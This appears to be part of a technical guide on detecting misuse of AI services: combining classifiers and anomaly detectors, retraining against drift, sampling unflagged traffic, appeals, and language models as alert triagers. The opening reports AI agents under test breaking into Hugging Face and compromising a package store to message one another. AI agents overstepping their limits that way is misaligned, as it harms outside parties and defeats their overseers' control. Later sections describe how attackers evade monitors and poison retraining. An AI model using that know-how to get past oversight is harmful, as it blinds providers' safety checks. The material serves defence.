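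In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), the attack used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days, nearly three a minute.

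Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week and analysed it, largely with its own AI. It found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. "AI" could mean a learned baseline, a language model that reads alerts, or both, so the incident isn't evidence for one kind of detector over another.

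In a passage quoted by Cyber Daily, Hugging Face describes thousands of actions by the agents, spread across many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code). Baselines for individual sandboxes would have been useless, because a sandbox that exists for only a few minutes has no history to compare its activity with. Baselines for the accounts whose credentials were stolen were probably more useful, because the company's own services used those accounts and left a record of normal activity.

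OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes earlier signs of trouble on OpenAI's own side. In May, agents used Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to communicate with one another. Agents then compromised the same system, which led to an outage in early July. A service-account baseline should pick up agents exchanging messages through a package store because that use is odd, whereas an outage has many innocent causes.

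OpenAI also reports that it detected something unexpected itself, so the order of the public announcements doesn't show who noticed first. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed its models' involvement on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. Hugging Face didn't know then which language model was behind the attack. Before anyone had publicly identified whose agents were responsible, it had established which datasets and credentials the intruder reached.

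## Combining the detectors and keeping them current

A provider that faces dangerous requests, model copying and theft of its weights has to run several detectors and decide what each may do on its own. This table gives a starting point for four threats:

| Threat | Detector to start with | What it scores | What an alert justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Known harmful content** | Supervised classifier | Each exchange, in the context of the conversation | Stopping the answer or switching to a weaker model, then reviewing the account if flags recur |
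| **New attack style** | Unsupervised detector on embeddings or activations | Clusters of similar exchanges | Human review, with blocking only after a reviewer confirms harm |
| **Coordinated accounts** | Links such as shared payment methods, then a comparison with normal traffic | A group of accounts | Identity checks and throttling, then bans if the accounts prove to have one operator |
| **Insider copying** | Transfer caps and two-person approval, then a learned baseline | One person or service account, over a day and over 30 days | Blocking any transfer above the cap, and an inquiry if only the baseline raises an alert |

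A classifier flags the content of an answer, so blocking that answer is proportionate even if the classifier is sometimes wrong. An unusual cluster shows only that something is different, so a reviewer has to find out what changed.

### Alerting on either detector or on both

Take the hypothetical provider with 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful exchanges and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. Suppose that it adds an unsupervised detector that catches 50% and flags 1%. If the two detectors' errors are independent:

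```
either fires:   TPR = 1 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.95     FPR = 1 − 0.9995 × 0.99 ≈ 0.0105
both fire:      TPR = 0.90 × 0.50     = 0.45     FPR = 0.0005 × 0.01     = 0.000005
```

| Alert when | Attacks caught | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The classifier fires** | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| **The unsupervised detector fires** | 50 | 100,000 | 0.05% |
| **Either fires** | 95 | 105,000 | 0.09% |
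| **Both fire** | 45 | 50 | 47% |

Alerting when either detector fires catches five more attacks than the classifier alone but adds 100,000 false alerts. False alerts also add up when several classifiers run together. Anthropic can run a number of them at once, each for a different type of harm. Ten classifiers with a false-positive rate of 0.05% each could together flag up to 0.5% of harmless exchanges.

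Requiring both detectors to flag an event before raising an alert removes 99% of the classifier's false alerts but loses half of its detections. This rule is poor at finding new attacks, because if the classifier catches only 1% of a new attack style, both detectors will flag only 0.5% of it.

In a cascade whose second stage can clear alerts, an alert stands only if both stages flag it. In *UNAD+* (2026), a supervised second stage significantly reduced the false positives of an unsupervised detector on two public network traffic datasets. But the second stage can also clear a new attack that only the unsupervised detector noticed, so a person should still review some of the cleared anomalies.

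It is often simpler to give the detectors separate jobs. The classifier can block answers automatically, while the unsupervised detector sends its 200 highest-scoring clusters to reviewers each day. The unsupervised detector's false alarms then take up a fixed amount of staff time and never block a customer.

### Detectors that make the same mistakes

Independence means that one detector's error on an item doesn't change the chance that the other errs on it. This has to hold separately for attacks and for harmless exchanges. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use a formula that doesn't assume it:

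```
P(both err)  =  p₁p₂  +  ρ × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )
```

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are independent. If *ρ* is only 0.1 for the false alarms above, requiring both detectors to agree produces about 2,300 false alerts a day instead of 50. Precision falls from 47% to 1.9%, barely better than the classifier alone, and half of the detections are still lost. Such a correlation is plausible because a toxicology laboratory's questions look both dangerous and unusual.

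Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often detectors missed the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. A set of written rules missed 13.4% and a language-model judge missed 10.5%. Only 1.3% of the actions got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. With two judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with an expected 1.1%. A second detector therefore helps more if it works differently from the first.

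A detector's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to how much it will add to other detectors. When Yang extended the rules, their miss rate fell by a fifth, but the extension added nothing to any group of three judges, because for each action the new rules caught, at least one judge in every group had already caught it. None of the actions came from an attacker trying to evade the monitors, so the near-independence of rules and judges may not hold against such an attacker.

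Combined detectors can also raise more false alarms than separate tests suggest. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated from individual tests that seven safeguards would together refuse 60% of a set of harmless requests, but the assembled system refused 83%. This was partly because some safeguards change the text that later ones receive. Operators therefore need to test the whole system as well as each safeguard.

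### How quickly a fixed classifier goes out of date

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

They then retrained it every week. In one version, people labelled all the new data. In the other, the classifier labelled the data itself and trained on its own answers. These are the shares of jailbreaks caught:

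| Initial data with human labels | False-positive rate | No retraining | Weekly, human labels | Weekly, own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One month** | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| **One week** | 0.3% | 95.5% | 99.8% | 97.3% |

With a month of good labels, the classifier kept up without further human work, but with only a week of them it did worse and couldn't reach a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Self-labelling works if the classifier still detects most new attacks when they first appear, because it then labels them correctly and learns their variations.

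The dataset probably makes this easier than it would be in practice. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from just 76 templates on a website, which the researchers sampled according to their popularity over time, so much of the new data repeated familiar wording. The attacks are also all single messages, and the researchers assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector.

The team built a second monitor to find unfamiliar attacks by testing what a prompt does. When a moderation classifier flags the model's answer, the monitor separates the possible jailbreak from the request inside it and tries the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests. It raises an alert if the answers contain at least five kinds of harm. Piet and colleagues call this monitor unsupervised because it needs no jailbreak labels, although the moderation classifier it relies on is supervised.

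The monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The classifier was better on these familiar attacks. The order reversed for two automated attacks that were absent from the dataset:

| Unseen attack | Caught by the monitor | Caught by the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **AutoDAN** | 51% | 10% |
| **GCG** | 79% | 14% |

Running the monitor on everything the classifier had passed raised detection on the main dataset from 99.8% to 99.9%, and false positives from 1% to 1.1%. For the hypothetical provider, that would mean 10,000 more false alerts a day to catch one more attack every ten days. The monitor is therefore worth running to catch new attacks, with analysts reading its alerts. It acts only after the model has answered, so it can't prevent the first successful use of a jailbreak.

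### Turning anomalies into training data

Once analysts confirm a new attack, they can add it to the classifier's training data. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe such a loop at Sangfor, a Chinese security company that sells a classifier for AI services:

1. **Score.** The system measures the average distance between a conversation's embedding and its ten nearest training examples.
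2. **Group.** It clusters the conversations that score above the 99th percentile of the training data.
3. **Review.** Security staff examine clusters of at least 30 conversations and decide whether each is a new harm, a harmless change or noise.
4. **Generate.** For a confirmed harm, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples.
5. **Retrain and test.** The team deploys the new classifier only if it handles the new threat well and hasn't become much worse on earlier ones.

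The harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones. For gambling, the harmful set includes coaching on how to bet, while the harmless set discusses the same games and discourages gambling. After retraining, the detection rate for such requests rose from 43% to 99%, and the false-positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%.

Between April and June 2026, the process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor examples. The rounds that Ming and colleagues timed each took 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours by hand. Sangfor's definition of harm follows the content rules of its market. For example, one of the new threats was false claims about territorial sovereignty.

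An update loop that relies on anomalies as its trigger will miss threats that look normal. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that updates itself when an input looks unusual, and it recognised 95.5% of unseen jailbreaks in their tests. Of six of Sangfor's threats, its trigger missed every example of two, both of them kinds of misinformation written in ordinary language, and caught only 20% to 60% of the examples of the other four. Sangfor learns of new harmful topics mainly from customers, so the loop also needs to take in customer complaints.

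### Why reviewers must also read unflagged traffic

Suppose a new attack style adds 400 harmful exchanges a day and the classifier catches 1% of them. Reviewers who read only alerts see four more real attacks a day than usual, and precision rises slightly. The log records the other 396 as harmless. If the provider retrains on that log, the classifier learns to label the new attack as harmless.

Misses can bias results far more than false positives do. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of an AI labeller on LinkedIn records, in which reviewers also read records the labeller hadn't flagged. Misses caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the results (90% interval 57% to 99%). The share was only 12% in a simulation with random errors, so the figure doesn't carry over to misuse detection, but an audit of flagged records alone would not have found the misses.

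A simple random sample avoids every detector's bias but finds few attacks. The provider above misses 406 attacks a day in 10 million exchanges, so 1,000 random exchanges have only a 4% chance of including one. It is more efficient to divide the traffic and sample the suspicious part more heavily. If half of the missed attacks are among the 100,000 exchanges with the highest anomaly scores, reviewers who read 1,000 of those will find about two:

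```
estimated misses  =  (exchanges in the group / exchanges reviewed) × misses found
                  =  (100,000 / 1,000) × 2  =  200
```

Reviewers should still read a random 1,000 of the other 9.9 million each day, because the anomaly score also misses some attacks. If they find no attacks in one day's sample, up to about 30,000 a day could remain in that group. If they find none for 30 days, that limit falls to about 1,000 a day. The sample can reveal a common kind of misuse that every detector misses, but it can't rule out a rare one. Reviewers can also look for missed attacks in clusters where the classifier's flag rate looks wrong.

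### Drift after a launch

Normal activity can change overnight. If a new model doubles the number of tokens each account uses, every account moves up by 0.3 on the logarithmic scale in the earlier table of account features, or 0.6 standard deviations. If the values follow a bell curve, the share of accounts more than three standard deviations above the old average rises from 0.13% to 0.82%. With 500,000 accounts, alerts would increase from about 700 a day to 4,100 without any new abuse.

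The provider can look for the cause of a rise in alerts by comparing scores across groups of customers. A launch affects long-standing, verified customers as well as new ones, and a large new client changes one organisation's traffic. An attack campaign is more likely to appear in accounts that share a payment method or prompt template. Drift can also lower the number of alerts. If a change makes attacks look more ordinary, only planted attacks or reviews of unflagged traffic will expose the problem.

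The provider then has to refresh the baseline without letting attack traffic into it. In the copying experiments, 1% contamination roughly halved detection of diluted attacks. The provider can use verified customers' traffic, keep the old baseline for comparison, and hold new traffic back for about 30 days so that investigators have time to remove abusive accounts. It should also test the new baseline on copies of past attacks before using it.

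Limiting each account's contribution to the baseline can increase a campaign's share of it if the campaign uses many accounts. Suppose that a campaign sends 1% of a provider's 10 million daily requests, and the baseline includes one request from each of the provider's 500,000 accounts. The campaign's share of the baseline falls to 0.2% if it uses 1,000 accounts, but rises to 5% if it uses 25,000. The limit should therefore apply to groups of linked accounts.

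### How attackers adapt

Attackers adapt to whatever a detector measures, for example by rewording a request until it passes a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a linear probe that separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts they had optimised to evade it.

Attackers try to evade unsupervised detectors by looking ordinary. They can write fluently, divide work among accounts, or change their behaviour slowly enough that a self-updating baseline adapts to it. In the same study, two filters designed to detect odd text gave no measurable protection against fluent attacks. The supervised guard model did much better, but its advantage varied by attack, so operators need to test against several.

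Attackers can exploit retraining. If a classifier learns from its own labels, an attacker can send borderline requests that it accepts, and each round of retraining may shift the boundary a little further. Partly to prevent this poisoning, Ming and colleagues keep a person in the loop, which takes about two hours per threat.

Blocking a request immediately shows the attacker which wording failed, while banning the account several days later reveals less. The provider should still block weapons content at once, but it can respond to model copying by slowing the accounts down while it looks for the rest of the group.

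### Matching the response to the evidence

A provider can choose a response by comparing what it costs an honest customer with the harm it prevents. These figures are invented:

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Harm prevented if the account is abusive | Best choice when the chance of abuse is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extra verification** | $50 | $5,000 | 1% to 18% |
| **Throttling** | $500 | $7,000 | 18% to 79% |
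| **Ban** | $10,000 | $9,500 | Above 79% |

Each boundary is where the extra harm prevented equals the extra cost. Moving from throttling to a ban prevents another $2,500 of harm but costs an honest customer another $9,500, so the chance of abuse must exceed 9,500 / (9,500 + 2,500), or 79%. If the precisions calculated earlier applied to accounts, an alert from the classifier (1.8% precision) would justify verification, and alerts from both detectors (47%) would justify throttling. A ban would need further evidence from a reviewer.

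Google lists similar steps for its Gemini API: emailing the customer, temporarily limiting use, temporarily suspending access and, as a last resort, closing the account. Its staff can confirm or correct automatic flags. The only models it may train on the logged data are its enforcement models. It keeps prompts and answers for 55 days, which limits how far back an investigator can trace a slow campaign.

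OpenAI responds differently to different signals. According to *Why am I receiving a 'Suspicious Activity Alert?'*, odd sign-ins, sudden spikes and too many simultaneous sessions can trigger an alert, which is often only a precaution. For cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews activity, and acknowledges that it sometimes flags legitimate research. *Cyber Safety* describes switching suspicious requests to a less capable model and offering security professionals a trusted-access programme.

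### Appeals

Appeals correct some mistakes and supply labelled false positives for retraining. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so about 11% of appeals succeeded, up from about 3% in both halves of 2025. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or judged appeals more generously, but the totals don't show which.

Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* explains that banned consumers can still log in to appeal or export their data. That reduces the damage from a mistaken ban, although a business may still lose a working application.

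A provider also needs a way to undo a batch of errors. OpenAI incorrectly suspended users on 5 June 2026 and restored them within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026). In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an appeal before OpenAI fixed a mass suspension, and said support then refused to reopen the case because the decision was final. OpenAI's representative replied that this ban came a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it. Whoever is right, a provider should record which detector and version led to each ban, so that it can reopen every affected case when it finds a fault.

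### Language models as first reviewers

Language models can sort alerts before people see them, but they may dismiss real attacks. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 network alerts, 225 of which concerned attacks. The model had to search the logs for evidence and then dismiss or escalate each alert. The researchers tried five ways of organising its work, and with each one it dismissed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

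The model often treated a search that returned no results as evidence that nothing was wrong. Asking it to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. In one version, self-review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and in another it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong.

The team then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. This system missed 3.1% of attack alerts and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. If the same error rates held for the hypothetical provider's 5,090 daily alerts, reviewers would receive about 87 of the 90 real attacks and 59 false alarms. However, the researchers designed the system after studying failures on the same alerts, and nearly all the attacks were two kinds of website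 scanning.

Models do better when someone has already gathered the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly using the network recordings supplied with the alerts. On a second set, it dismissed all 30 false alarms but missed one of the five real attacks. Five attacks are too few to estimate how many it would miss in live use.

Attackers can also write text meant to influence the model reading it. A model that sorts alerts should therefore treat logged text as evidence, never as instructions, and people should regularly read a random sample of the alerts it dismisses.
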